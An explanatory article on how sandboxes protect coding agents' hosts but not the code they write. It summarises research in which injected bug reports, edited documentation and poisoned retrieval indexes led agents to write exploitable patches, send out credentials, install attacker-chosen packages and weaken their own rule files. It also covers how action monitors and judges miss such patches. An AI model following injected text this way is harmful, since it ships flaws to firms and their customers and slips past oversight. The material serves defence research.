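# Sandboxed coding agents and the security of the code they write

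## What a sandbox protects, and what it leaves unchecked

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands to complete a programming task described in ordinary language. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. Because the agent runs commands, often with its user's permissions, a mistake or an attack could delete files, leak passwords or install malware. The makers of these agents therefore offer a sandbox, which limits the files the agent can access and the network addresses it can reach. Software outside the model enforces these limits.

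A sandbox limits what can happen to the host, the computer the agent runs on, but it does not check whether the code the agent returns is safe. Outsiders can influence that code because the agent reads much text that its user did not write.

### How a coding agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the centre of Codex. The program combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

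Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes what typically happens when a programmer asks the agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant source files, edits them, and runs the tests again. If the user wants, it then submits the result as a patch, a proposed set of changes to the project's code. Many projects use continuous integration (CI) to automatically build, test, and sometimes release each patch. The agent's closing message to the user may be a single sentence, and Bolin points out that the main output is often the code.

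The appending step matters most for security. Every file, error message and web page that the agent opens goes into the same prompt as the user's request. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes guidance on software security, lists bug reports, comments on proposed changes, the documentation of other people's software, release notes and web pages among the text that arrives this way. All of this is fetched content, meaning text the agent reads while working that its user did not write, and some of it comes from people the user has never heard of.

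### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Prompt injection is text in fetched content that a model follows as if its user had given the instruction. The name dates from 2022 and echoes that of an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is a language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database executes it as a command. The flaw in the example further on allows this attack.

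Parameterised queries fix that problem. The program sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database engine can never interpret the text as an instruction, whatever it contains. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, one of its technical directors, argues that nothing equivalent exists for language models. A model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far, so it can't treat part of the prompt purely as data, the way a database treats a parameter. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) likewise says that syntax fixes the boundary between instructions and data in SQL, while in a prompt that boundary depends on context and is "ultimately undefined".

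Developers try to make models distinguish instructions from data. Codex assigns each item in the prompt a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give that item. Laboratories also train models to prioritize genuine instructions over text in the data that only looks like instructions, and build detectors for suspicious text. David C describes such methods as attempts to impose the distinction on a technology that does not make it, and expects them to reduce the risk but not remove it.

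Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports results for Claude Opus 4.7, no longer the company's newest model, on a benchmark of susceptibility to prompt injection. Attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. The second figure is more relevant to a patient attacker who can test and revise a text before anyone's agent reads it. Neither figure measures how often an injected agent writes vulnerable code, which researchers have measured separately in agents that repair bugs.

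If the model will sometimes follow the wrong text, it makes sense to limit what it can do when that happens. David C recommends such safeguards, which do not depend on a model's judgement, and the sandbox is the main one used for coding agents.

### File limits and network limits

OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the sandbox, which sets technical boundaries, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask a person before crossing one. Asking about everything worked badly in Claude Code, where Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more. Adding a sandbox, inside which the agent may act without asking, cut requests by 84%.

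The file limits let the agent write only inside the workspace, the project folder, unless the user grants more access. This protects settings files in the user's home folder that the computer runs automatically, for instance whenever a terminal opens. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that an attacker who got an agent to alter one could run code outside the sandbox and keep access to the machine after the agent had finished. NVIDIA also says the agent should be blocked from changing its own configuration files, even inside the workspace, because they can affect later sessions. Limits on reading are looser. NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the workspace but does not list this among its mandatory controls, and according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, Claude Code by default can read the whole computer except certain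 denied directories.

Codex keeps network access off by default for the commands it runs, and Claude Code's sandbox allows only approved domains. These network limits stop a hijacked agent from sending out passwords or private source code, fetching malware, or opening a connection that lets an attacker control the machine directly. Network and file limits depend on each other. An agent that can read a secret can send it out if nothing limits its network access, and Anthropic warns that an agent without file limits could tamper with the system to gain network access.

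In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. In 24 of 25 runs, the agent sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The attacker's instructions came through the user, so there was nothing unusual for the model to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped the attack.

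Many programmers run coding agents without a sandbox. Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents for *SideKernel*, a paper presenting a sandbox for Apple computers, and found that fewer than 40% ran their agents in a sandbox. The respondents came from the author's professional network, a start-up community in Zurich, and university forums, and Prasakis treats the number as anecdotal.

The same paper assumes the worst case, in which the agent has turned hostile for whatever reason and has full control inside the sandbox. Its list of what to defend includes the host, the files on it that the user has not shared with the sandbox, the data inside the sandbox that an attacker might want to steal, and other people's machines that the agent might attack over the network, but it leaves out the patch the agent writes.

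### Output integrity

Output integrity means that delivered code does what the user asked and contains nothing an outsider caused to be added. An agent can respect every limit on the host and still deliver code that fails this standard, or meet the standard without running in a sandbox.

A better sandbox would not close this gap. Protecting the host requires decisions an operating system can make mechanically, such as whether a file path lies inside the workspace or an address is on the approved list. Output integrity depends on what the code means, but the operating system treats a safe line and a dangerous line written to the same source file alike, as permitted writes. The agent needs permission to write there to do its job.

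In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, a July 2026 report from the company Pillar Security, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel found that files an agent wrote inside the sandbox could affect the host when trusted programs later used them. The agent's code can also do harm elsewhere, even if the host stays safe.

### A customer lookup, checked rule by rule

Suppose a developer asks a sandboxed agent to add a customer lookup to a firm's web application, so that a visitor can type a surname and see the matching record. The agent reads the project, notes which database library it uses, and opens a page of documentation for that library on a site the firm has approved. An outsider has edited the page. Following the edited page, the agent writes code that joins whatever the visitor types to the fixed part of the database query and sends the result to the database as a single string.

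Security courses use this flaw as a standard example. The query works for the surname Smith but may fail for O'Brien, because SQL uses the apostrophe to mark where a piece of text ends. A visitor who deliberately types SQL can get the database to execute it. This is the injection attack that parameterised queries prevent. David C says an attacker could extract or alter the entire database, or even run their own code on the database server.

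Now take the sandbox's rules one at a time.

| Rule | Harm it prevents | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Write only inside the workspace | Tampering with system files and files that run automatically | Edited one source file and one test file, both in the workspace |
| Leave the agent's configuration alone | Lasting influence over later sessions | Changed no configuration |
| Keep out of files the user has closed to reading | Theft of keys and passwords | Read only project files |
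| Contact only approved addresses | Leaks, remote control, malware downloads | Opened one page on an approved site and sent out nothing private |
| Ask before crossing a boundary | Exceptions that nobody has agreed to | Crossed none, so had nothing to ask |

The agent obeyed all five. (In Claude Code the sandbox proper covers only shell commands, and separate permission rules govern the tools that edit files and fetch pages. The result is the same under either set of rules.)

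The agent's tests pass too. One looks up a customer who exists, the other looks up a customer who does not, and the joined query gives the right answer both times. Neither test supplies the kind of input that would expose the flaw. OWASP warns that when the same agent writes the code and the tests, passing tests provide no independent assurance. It advises adding hostile and malformed inputs that the AI did not generate, and having people write the security-critical tests by hand.

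The developer sees a working feature and merges the patch. CI runs the same tests, they pass again, and the firm releases the new version. Perhaps months later, somebody finds the lookup page, types SQL into it, and compromises the server that holds the customer records. The attack doesn't affect the developer's laptop, which the sandbox was there to protect. If the firm sells its application to other companies, each of them also has the flaw on its own servers.

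A stronger sandbox would not have changed this. Some products run the agent in a virtual machine with its own operating system, which makes it much harder for a hostile program to reach the host, but the same patch would still leave the virtual machine and go to the same server. Cutting off the agent's network access would have stopped it from opening that page, but it would still have read the project's files, its dependencies and any bug report the developer asked it to deal with. Turning off network access for commands does not always keep out web text either. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex by default searches a stored index of web pages, and advises users to treat even these results as untrusted.

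Coding assistants write vulnerable code even without an outsider's influence. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) says so, and also cites earlier work in which poisoned context raised the rate. A careful test for joined queries would catch the flaw whatever its origin. But an outsider can choose targets in a way that a model's own mistakes do not, since someone who controls a page about one database library can aim at the projects that use it. A reviewer can't tell from the finished line of code whether the flaw came from an outsider or from the model's own mistake.

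### Where the vendors draw the boundary

The companies that publish sandboxing advice do not claim to have solved this, though some of their sentences are easy to over-read.

NVIDIA is the most direct, noting that its guidance leaves out risks from "inaccurate or adversarially manipulated output", which it treats as "user-level responsibilities". The lookup query is that kind of output, so NVIDIA's detailed file and network controls don't guarantee that it is safe.

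OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, which covers the cloud version of Codex, lists the "inclusion of malware or vulnerabilities" among the risks of going online, along with prompt injection, the theft of code or secrets, and the use of material under restrictive licences. Internet access is off by default while the agent works. OpenAI advises users who turn it on to allow only the domains they need and to always review Codex's output and work log. For Codex generally, it tells users to treat suggestions "like any other PR", or pull request, the usual way for a programmer to submit a patch for another to check. An optional automatic reviewer can take over some approval decisions, but it examines only actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox, so edits to the project's source code inside the sandbox get no extra review.

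Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced sandboxing in Claude Code, states that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated" and cannot affect the user's overall security. The next sentence is narrower and concerns only the host and its secrets: a compromised Claude Code cannot steal the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, or contact an attacker's server. The company's technical documentation lists further harms that the sandbox prevents, such as changes to system files and downloads from unauthorised domains, but none of them concerns the safety of the code the agent writes. The sandbox therefore protects the machine, to the extent that the user has configured the limits well, but does not protect against unsafe code in the agent's patch.

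Anthropic's *How we approach security* makes the user "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval". In its account of how it contains Claude, the company says the "local workspace" remains exposed when Claude Code goes wrong. Damage confined to one folder might be a modest loss when an assistant is tidying up documents, but a coding agent's folder holds the software that the firm is about to copy onto its own or its customers' servers.

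Automatic checks inside that folder are limited. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a feature that replaces most permission requests with two layers of screening. The first scans fetched content before the model reads it and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. The second is a classifier, a model that judges whether a proposed action is safe and within what the user asked for. Edits to files in the project skip the classifier, partly to avoid delay and partly because they are "reviewable via version control", the system that records every change so that people can inspect and undo it. In the lookup case, that leaves the first layer as the only automatic check, and a documentation page that shows a bad way to build a query may not look like a hijacking attempt. The firm can use version control to undo the flawed line, but only after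 somebody notices the flaw.

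## Bug reports that led repair agents to write vulnerable patches

The customer lookup example was invented, but researchers have run attacks of this kind on working coding agents and counted how often they succeed. Most of the experiments use bug reports instead of documentation pages. Almost anyone with an account can file a bug report, usually called an issue, on a public project, and some projects pass new issues to an agent that writes a patch. The attacker in these experiments controls the text of the issue but can't change the project's code, its tests or the agent.

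Issues are harder to defend against than most fetched content because the user wants the agent to act on them. A model could in principle ignore every instruction on a documentation page and still use its facts, but it could not fix a bug if it ignored every request in the issue. It has to judge which requests belong to the repair, and a request for vulnerable code can look much like a request for safe code.

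Most of the studies use SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with tests that fail before the bug is fixed and should pass afterwards, plus tests that already passed and should still pass. A patch that passes both sets counts as correct, whether or not it is secure.

### Vulnerable patches with no attacker

Peng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *When “Correct” Is Not Safe*, started with unaltered issues. They ran four models in Mini-SWE-Agent, a minimal open-source coding agent, kept only the patches that fixed the bug and passed every test, and used a model to check those patches for security flaws. The check flagged as vulnerable 6.0% of the correct patches from Qwen3-Coder, 5.0% from Kimi K2, 4.5% from GPT-5 mini and 4.3% from Claude Sonnet 4. The counts are small, with Claude's rate representing four patches out of 92. When the same models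 ran in two other agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, the rates ranged from zero to about 4%.

Many SWE-bench issues concern ordinary bugs with little bearing on security, so the 4% to 6% rate shouldn't be generalized to all code written by AI. Agents do much worse on benchmarks built around security-sensitive tasks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented one such benchmark, SusVibes, at the machine learning conference ICML. Across 12 combinations of agent and model, on average fewer than 10% of solutions were secure. Hinting at the type of flaw to avoid raised the share of secure solutions by only about 3 percentage points, while the share of working solutions fell by as much as 7 points.

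Newer models have only slightly narrowed the gap between working code and secure code. In June 2026, the security firm Endor Labs published results from a benchmark that scores function and security separately (reported in Hyrax 2026, a company blog). Claude Fable 5 produced working code for 59.8% of tasks and secure code for 19.0%. The best combination on the leaderboard, the coding tool Cursor with GPT-5.5, reached 84.9% and 24.0%, so about seven in ten of its working solutions were vulnerable.

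Even an agent told to repair a known vulnerability can pass the test without removing the flaw. *PatchBench* (2026) describes a flaw in mruby, a small version of Ruby, that lets a crafted program make the software read memory it shouldn't. The developers corrected the compiler, where the error began. The agent instead added a check where the crash appeared, which stopped the supplied test from crashing but didn't fix the cause. With Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol, 81% of patches changed a function that was active when the program crashed. That is sometimes the right place for a fix, but the benchmark selects tasks where it isn't.

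### Twelve agents and four chosen flaws

Peng and colleagues then altered each issue by adding advice that would produce one chosen flaw if the agent followed it. They paired the four models with the three agents and tested each pair only on issues it had already fixed in unaltered form, so that a failure under attack would not just reflect a hard bug. The attacker got a single attempt and knew nothing about the agent's internals. A well-meaning developer could also introduce bad advice by copying it into an issue from somewhere else.

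The four flaws come from a standard catalogue of software weaknesses:

- Information exposure writes private data, such as a password, to a place where people who shouldn't see it can read it.
- Cross-site scripting puts a visitor's text into a web page in a form that other visitors' browsers run as code.
- SQL injection is the flaw in the customer lookup.
- Code injection makes the program itself execute text that an outsider supplies.

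An attack succeeded only if the patch fixed the reported bug, passed all the tests and contained the flaw the attacker had chosen. The attack success rate is therefore the share of issues that still got a correct patch, multiplied by the share of those correct patches that had the flaw. For Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands, with information exposure as the chosen flaw, that is 77.8% times 71.4%, or 55.6%.

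| Agent and model | Information exposure | Cross-site scripting | SQL injection | Code injection | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder | 15.0% | 4.3% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 20.1% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Kimi K2 | 38.9% | 7.0% | 0.7% | 13.8% | 46.6% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5 mini | 24.5% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 30.0% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.2% |
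| SWE-agent, Qwen3-Coder | 43.0% | 6.1% | 1.8% | 8.2% | 48.5% |
| SWE-agent, Kimi K2 | 21.2% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 7.2% | 28.8% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 50.0% | 27.4% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 62.9% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.3% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 56.3% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 17.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 18.1% |
| OpenHands, Kimi K2 | 27.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 28.8% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 mini | 40.7% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.6% |
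| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.6% |
| Average of the twelve | 36.8% | 5.4% | 0.9% | 3.4% | 40.9% |

Most of the successes are in the first column. Peng and colleagues suggest that agents often add logging while they debug, so a request to log more seems harmless, whereas they are trained to avoid code that executes text from outside sources. The attacks almost never produced SQL injection vulnerabilities. Six of the twelve pairs never wrote one, and GPT-5 mini in Mini-SWE-Agent wrote them slightly less often under attack than without an attack. The choice of tasks may partly explain this, since SWE-bench includes projects such as an astronomy library, where a bug may not involve a database.

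The attack success rate averaged 14.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 13.7% for GPT-5 mini, 10.5% for Kimi K2 and 8.3% for Qwen3-Coder. The study takes this as a sign that more capable models are easier to attack because they follow instructions better. The table only partly supports this. Claude Sonnet 4's high average comes almost entirely from information exposure, and on the other three flaws it averaged about 0.5%, the lowest of the four models. It seems to have avoided code that looks dangerous but readily written private data to a log.

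SWE-agent averaged 14.7%, Mini-SWE-Agent 10.4% and OpenHands 9.7%. Some of the samples behind these averages are small. The two OpenHands figures of 40.7% and 55.6% represent 22 and 30 patches, each from 54 issues.

As a simple defence, the researchers also added a sentence to the agent's standing instructions telling it to avoid risky patterns and keep things secure and private. In Mini-SWE-Agent, this cut information exposure from 54.2% to 43.3% for Kimi K2 and from 19.0% to 17.9% for Qwen3-Coder. SQL injection, already rare, disappeared for both models, but code injection rose from 1.2% to 3.6% for Qwen3-Coder.

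### Clean steps followed by a vulnerable patch

Peng and colleagues tested whether a company could catch such an attack by monitoring the steps an agent takes before it writes the patch. They first recorded Mini-SWE-Agent working on an unaltered issue, including the files it read, the commands it ran and its written reasoning, and stopped just before the first edit. They then added the attacker's text to the issue, replayed the recorded steps after it, and let the model continue from there. Every step before the first edit therefore came from a run with no attack in it.

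The patches were still often vulnerable. For information exposure, Kimi K2's attack success rate was 47.5% with the clean steps and 54.2% without them, and Qwen3-Coder's went up, from 19.0% to 25.0%. The rarer flaws moved in both directions. (Kimi K2's 54.2% is itself well above the 38.9% in the main table for the same agent and flaw, so differences of several points between runs shouldn't carry much weight.)

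The researchers attribute this to contamination of the model's internal state, meaning that the model stores a representation of the hostile text when it first reads the issue and draws on it later. They acknowledge that they did not look inside the models to check. A simpler explanation may be enough, namely that the attacker's text is still in the prompt when the model writes the patch.

On either account, a control that monitors only actions has little evidence that a patch is vulnerable. The agent opens sensible files, runs the project's tests and contacts no strange address. Only the content of the edit differs, and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does not check edits to project files. Long or erratic runs are not a warning sign either. Vulnerable patches were generally more common in runs with fewer calls to the model, perhaps because on easy tasks the agent takes an insecure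 shortcut that still passes the tests.

Peng and colleagues conclude that monitoring an agent's behaviour is insufficient. They did not test a monitor, though, and given their result, one that reads the code in each edit might still work.

### 750 altered issues

The experiment used Qwen3-Coder, one of the four models under test, to decide which patches were vulnerable. *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) later checked the code more directly, requiring that the program could reach the vulnerable code. Its attack revised each issue over as many as ten rounds in response to the target agent's patches, and at its most successful, 91% of the correct patches contained an exploitable flaw. Earlier methods adapted for comparison, including the one from Peng's group, all stayed below 20%. The studies thus disagree partly about what counts as a vulnerability.

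Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, wanted a fixed set of attacks that anyone could run against any agent. They took 150 tasks from SWE-bench and made five altered issues for each, 750 in all. Each of the five aims at a different flaw:

- command execution, where the program runs a command that an attacker supplies;
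- unsafe deserialisation, where stored data can run code as the program loads it;
- path traversal, where the program writes to files outside the folder it should use;
- denial of service, where a crafted input ties the program up;
- weak hashing, where the program protects sensitive values with an outdated method.

A model wrote the altered issues, and Mini-SWE-Agent tried to fix them using GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R. A patch counted as vulnerable only if it contained the intended flaw and connected it to the repaired code. The researchers also ran patched programs in an isolated container to confirm that the flaw could be triggered.

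They report three rates. Let N be the number of altered issues, F the number of patches that pass the tests, I the number that contain the working flaw, and S the number that do both. Then:

- Fix rate = F / N
- Injection success rate = I / N
- Attack success rate = S / N

For GPT-5-Mini, N is 750, F about 476, I about 613 and S about 394. The last column of the table below is S / F, the figure a project would want for a patch that has just passed its tests.

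| Model | Fix rate, original issues | Fix rate, altered issues | Injection success rate | Attack success rate | Vulnerable share of passing patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 55.3% | 63.5% | 81.7% | 52.5% | 83% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 76.0% | 72.9% | 75.2% | 54.0% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R | 67.3% | 64.1% | 76.3% | 48.5% | 76% |

The attack success rate averaged 51.7% and ranged from 40.0% for path traversal with DeepSeek-R to 64.0% for weak hashing with MiniMax-M2.5. In many of the failures, the agent did not fix the bug, which is why the last column is much higher than the one before it.

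The attack hardly interfered with the repair. GPT-5-Mini fixed more bugs from the altered issues than from the originals, possibly because the altered ones contained more detail about how to write the code. If fixing the bug and adding the flaw were unrelated, multiplying GPT-5-Mini's rates for each would predict that it did both 51.9% of the time. It did both 52.5% of the time, and the predictions for the other two models were just as close. Whether a patch passes the tests is therefore almost useless for predicting whether it contains the flaw.

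The test conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers kept an altered issue only if it had already worked on a stand-in agent, which ran a different model from the three under test. They also used the developers' real fix to choose which part of the program to target, and someone attacking an open bug wouldn't have that fix. The planted code took its dangerous input from environment variables, which are settings on the machine where the program runs. An outsider often can't change those, so an attacker would need a second weakness to exploit some of the flaws.

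The researchers also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, on the 206 altered issues that had worked on all three other models. For 85.4% of them, it wrote a vulnerable patch that passed the tests. The researchers suggest that better coding models might be easier to fool. The test can't show that, because it used only the most effective attacks, so 85.4% is not comparable with 51.7%. But even if Opus 4.5 had written no vulnerable patches for the other 544 issues, it would have written them for about 23% of the full set.

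### Screening the issue, the patch, or both

Other checks are needed if tests don't catch these patches. Trad and colleagues tried checks before and after the repair, using four models as judges (Gemini-3-F, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R) and two static analysis tools, Bandit and Semgrep. Accuracy is the share of all items that a check classified correctly. The F1 score combines the share of hostile items that a check caught with the share of its alarms that were correct.

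| Check | What it examined | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest accuracy | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a plain prompt | Issue | 44.5% | 38.2% (GPT-4o), 55.2% (Gemini-3-F) | 49.9% |
| Model with a list of warning signs | Issue | 62.3% | 58.6% (DeepSeek-R), 66.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 70.9% |
| Static analysis | Patch | 39.4% | 29.3% (Bandit), 49.5% (Semgrep) | 37.0% |
| Model judge | Patch and static analysis results | 55.4% | 53.2% (GPT-4o), 58.2% (Gemini-3-F) | 61.8% |
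| Combination | Issue, patch and static analysis results | 65.9% | 54.6% (GPT-4o), 75.8% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 72.4% |

Static analysis relies on rules about known dangerous code. It did best on command execution and deserialisation, where the dangerous function has a recognisable name, and worse on path traversal and denial of service, where the danger depends on context. Semgrep flagged between 31.6% and 39.6% of the patches from successful attacks, and Bandit between 10.4% and 13.2%. Model judges did better than static analysis on the flaws that depend on context and somewhat worse on the obvious ones.

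Judges did better when they saw the issue and the patch together, because they could compare the fix the report required with what the agent had written. On an older set of attacks, based on the work of Chen and colleagues, judges given both averaged 88.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 98.1%. The same judge fell to 75.8% on the new set, so a company that had tested its screen only on the older attacks would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

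To see why the combination missed so many, the researchers sampled 600 of its misses and had a model sort the judges' stated reasons. In 359 cases the judge treated the planted code as part of an ordinary bug fix or feature. In 161 it looked for an open statement of malicious intent and found none. In 19 it identified the dangerous behaviour but attributed it to poor engineering. The last two groups suggest that the judges gave too much weight to motive. A firm releasing the code needs to know whether it is safe, and an honest mistake can be as exploitable as a planted flaw.

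In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025) gave SWE-agent 51 hostile bug reports, and it produced the patch the attacker wanted in 90% of cases. Some of those reports were meant only to waste reviewers' time, so the 90% doesn't measure how often the agent wrote vulnerable code. The best filter on incoming reports blocked 47% of them, and checks on the finished patches, often with human help, worked in 58% of cases. One report asked SWE-agent to remove a security fix from Django, a widely used web framework. The agent removed it, and neither GitHub Copilot's automatic review nor CodeQL, a static analysis tool, flagged the change.

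### What 65.9% accuracy means when attacks are rare

Real projects receive far more honest issues than hostile ones. Suppose a project receives 1,000 issues, 10 of them hostile. If about half of the attacks succeed, as they did in Trad's experiment, 5 of the 1,000 patches will be vulnerable. A screen that correctly classifies 65.9% of both the vulnerable patches and the rest would catch about 3 of those 5 and wrongly flag about 340 of the other 995. Someone would then have to review about 343 flagged patches to find 3 vulnerable ones, and 2 more would go unflagged.

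The example assumes that 1% of issues are hostile, that half of those succeed, that every issue leads to a patch, and that the screen is equally accurate on hostile and benign issues. The last assumption probably doesn't hold for the screens in the study.

Bandit flagged only about one in eight of the vulnerable patches but classified 29.3% of all patches correctly, so most of its correct answers must have been sound patches that it left unflagged. This fits a test set in which about four in five patches were vulnerable. On such a set, flagging every patch would be about 80% accurate, so it makes little sense to compare these accuracies with a coin toss, as Trad and colleagues do. Assuming that mix, the published accuracy and F1 scores imply that the combined check caught roughly 58% of the vulnerable patches and wrongly flagged only about 2% of the sound ones.

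At those rates, the same project would still catch about 3 of the 5, but with 20 to 25 false alarms instead of 340, few enough for a small team to check. The 2% estimate is uncertain because it comes from about 100 sound patches per repair model, all from well-known Python projects. If it is roughly right, the main weakness of these screens is that they miss attacks, and false alarms are a smaller problem than the headline accuracy suggests.

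That changes if attacks are much rarer than 1%, as they seem to be on GitHub as a whole. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million issues, patches and comments for text that GitHub does not display to people but that an agent would read. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. At that rate, a screen with 2% false alarms would raise about 66,000 false alarms for every attack it examined. Their own screening also produced mostly false alarms. After an initial filter, the models they used labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but people checked each one and found that only 32 were real. The models had put the other 11 real attacks in a different category.

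The census covers only hidden text, so it would have missed hostile requests written in plain view, like those Peng's and Trad's agents received. Most of the 43 attacks aimed to steal an agent's credentials or misuse its access. At least one tried to change the code itself. In a small chat-game project where an agent turns players' requests into features, someone requested a command that would secretly award them a million points.

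### Harmful actions in commercial products

The experiments so far used research agents, but Singh, Yang and Chen (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, tested three commercial products, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, with the models GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They report that 66.5% of malicious issues got past every guardrail, both in the model and in the product around it. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, an entry in a catalogue of research on AI vulnerabilities, gives the count as 2,776 of 4,176 runs.

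It would be easy to set this beside Trad's 51.7% and conclude that commercial products do worse. The two studies measured different things. Singh and colleagues counted harmful actions that the agent took while it worked, and none of their four categories is a vulnerable patch. A blog article that shares the benchmark's name, *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), gives the success rate for each:

| Harmful action | Success rate | Main thing at risk |
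|---|---|---|
| Installing a software package the attacker chose | 96.6% | The host, and the product if the package stays in the project |
| Weakening the files that set rules for the agent | 84.7% | Later sessions, including the code they produce |
| Leaving a script that runs again later | 59.8% | The host |
| Using up the computer's resources | 24.9% | The host |

A well-configured sandbox should limit the last two. The first two can also affect output integrity. If the package becomes one of the project's dependencies, it ships to customers, and an agent whose rules have been loosened may write worse code later. The benchmark did not measure either effect in a finished patch.

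Of the 1,400 runs that failed, the article attributes 82.9% to a model explicitly refusing and 17.1% to a model deciding that the source of the request was untrustworthy. It attributes none to the products' own defences, including the sandbox and approval settings in Codex Desktop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 41.1% of the attacks and GPT-5.3 Codex 84.8%. In these set-ups, a request the model accepted generally went through. The benchmark tested only particular versions and settings, so this doesn't show that sandboxes are useless.

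Promptfoo cautions that all the malicious issues are variations on six real ones from two Python projects, and that every run used the same instruction from the developer. The instruction can greatly affect how often attacks succeed. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) describes tests of Codex with GPT-5.4 on projects that already contained hostile files. Attacks succeeded in 8.6% of runs when the user asked for a bug fix and 14.8% when the user asked for feature work. When the user asked the agent to run the project's tests, the rate was about four and a half times the bug-fix rate, because that task was more likely to execute the hostile files directly.

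### How far the rates carry over

Peng's group used one fixed text for each flaw, and the texts in Trad's benchmark don't change from one target to the next. A defender who had seen these texts could learn to block them, so the results overstate how well the attacks would keep working. But a real attacker can adapt. Chen and colleagues reached 91% with issues revised against the agent under attack. Trad and colleagues gave issues from that study, some of which they had to reconstruct, to three models the issues hadn't been tuned for, and the success rate was between 18.8% and 26.4%. Some of that drop may also come from a difference in how the studies defined success.

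The age of the models is a bigger reason for doubt. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2025, and the companies have replaced them several times since. Newer models resist some injections well. When the hidden attacks from GitHub were replayed against five models, they worked 19% of the time on one small, fast model, and Nakibly and Babo found that removing the hidden text first stopped them entirely. But most of those attacks involved an action that no bug fix needs, such as copying a password. Requests for code that a bug fix might plausibly include are a harder case, and the most recent evidence on them is Trad's check on Claude Opus 4.5, a model that is also no longer new.

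The biggest gap in both main experiments is that a patch counts as accepted once it passes the tests. Chen's group says it assumes a project that merges patches automatically once the tests pass, or one with a careless reviewer. A smaller share of attacks should reach a release where a person reads each patch, but neither Peng's group nor Trad's tested how many of its vulnerable patches a maintainer would accept.

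## Poisoned documentation and example code

Unlike a bug report, which someone gives to the agent, documentation and example code are things the agent looks up itself, often when it has to use an unfamiliar library. In the customer lookup example, the agent found the edited page without anyone sending it to the developer. An attacker has to publish something that a search will pick up, but doesn't need to know who will read it or when.

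### How an agent looks things up

An agent can search the project folder for a word, open the source code of a dependency, or query a web search engine. Some products also build an index, a stored collection of code and documentation that software can search by meaning. Combining such an index with a language model is known as retrieval-augmented generation. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, describe how a typical system of this kind writes code:

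1. The software converts every entry in the index into a list of numbers, so that entries about similar things get similar numbers.
2. It converts the programmer's request in the same way and picks out the entries whose numbers are closest.
3. A second model compares each of these candidates with the request and keeps the best few.
4. The system puts those few into the prompt beside the request, and the main model writes the code.

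The search in steps 2 and 3 selects for relevance and does not check safety, so a vulnerable example that does exactly what the programmer asked for is an excellent match.

In step 4, the model may follow an instruction in the passage, as in any prompt injection. It may also reuse code from the passage, including any flaws, since the purpose of retrieving examples is to reuse them.

For the attack to work, the poisoned text must get into the index or the search results, the search must select it, and the model must then write the flaw:

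P(flaw) = P(text is available) × P(search selects it) × P(model writes the flaw after reading it)

Most experiments assume the first factor and measure one or both of the last two. The poisoned text can contain instructions to add a flaw, examples of flawed code, or a recommendation for a package that the attacker controls.

### An instruction to add a flaw

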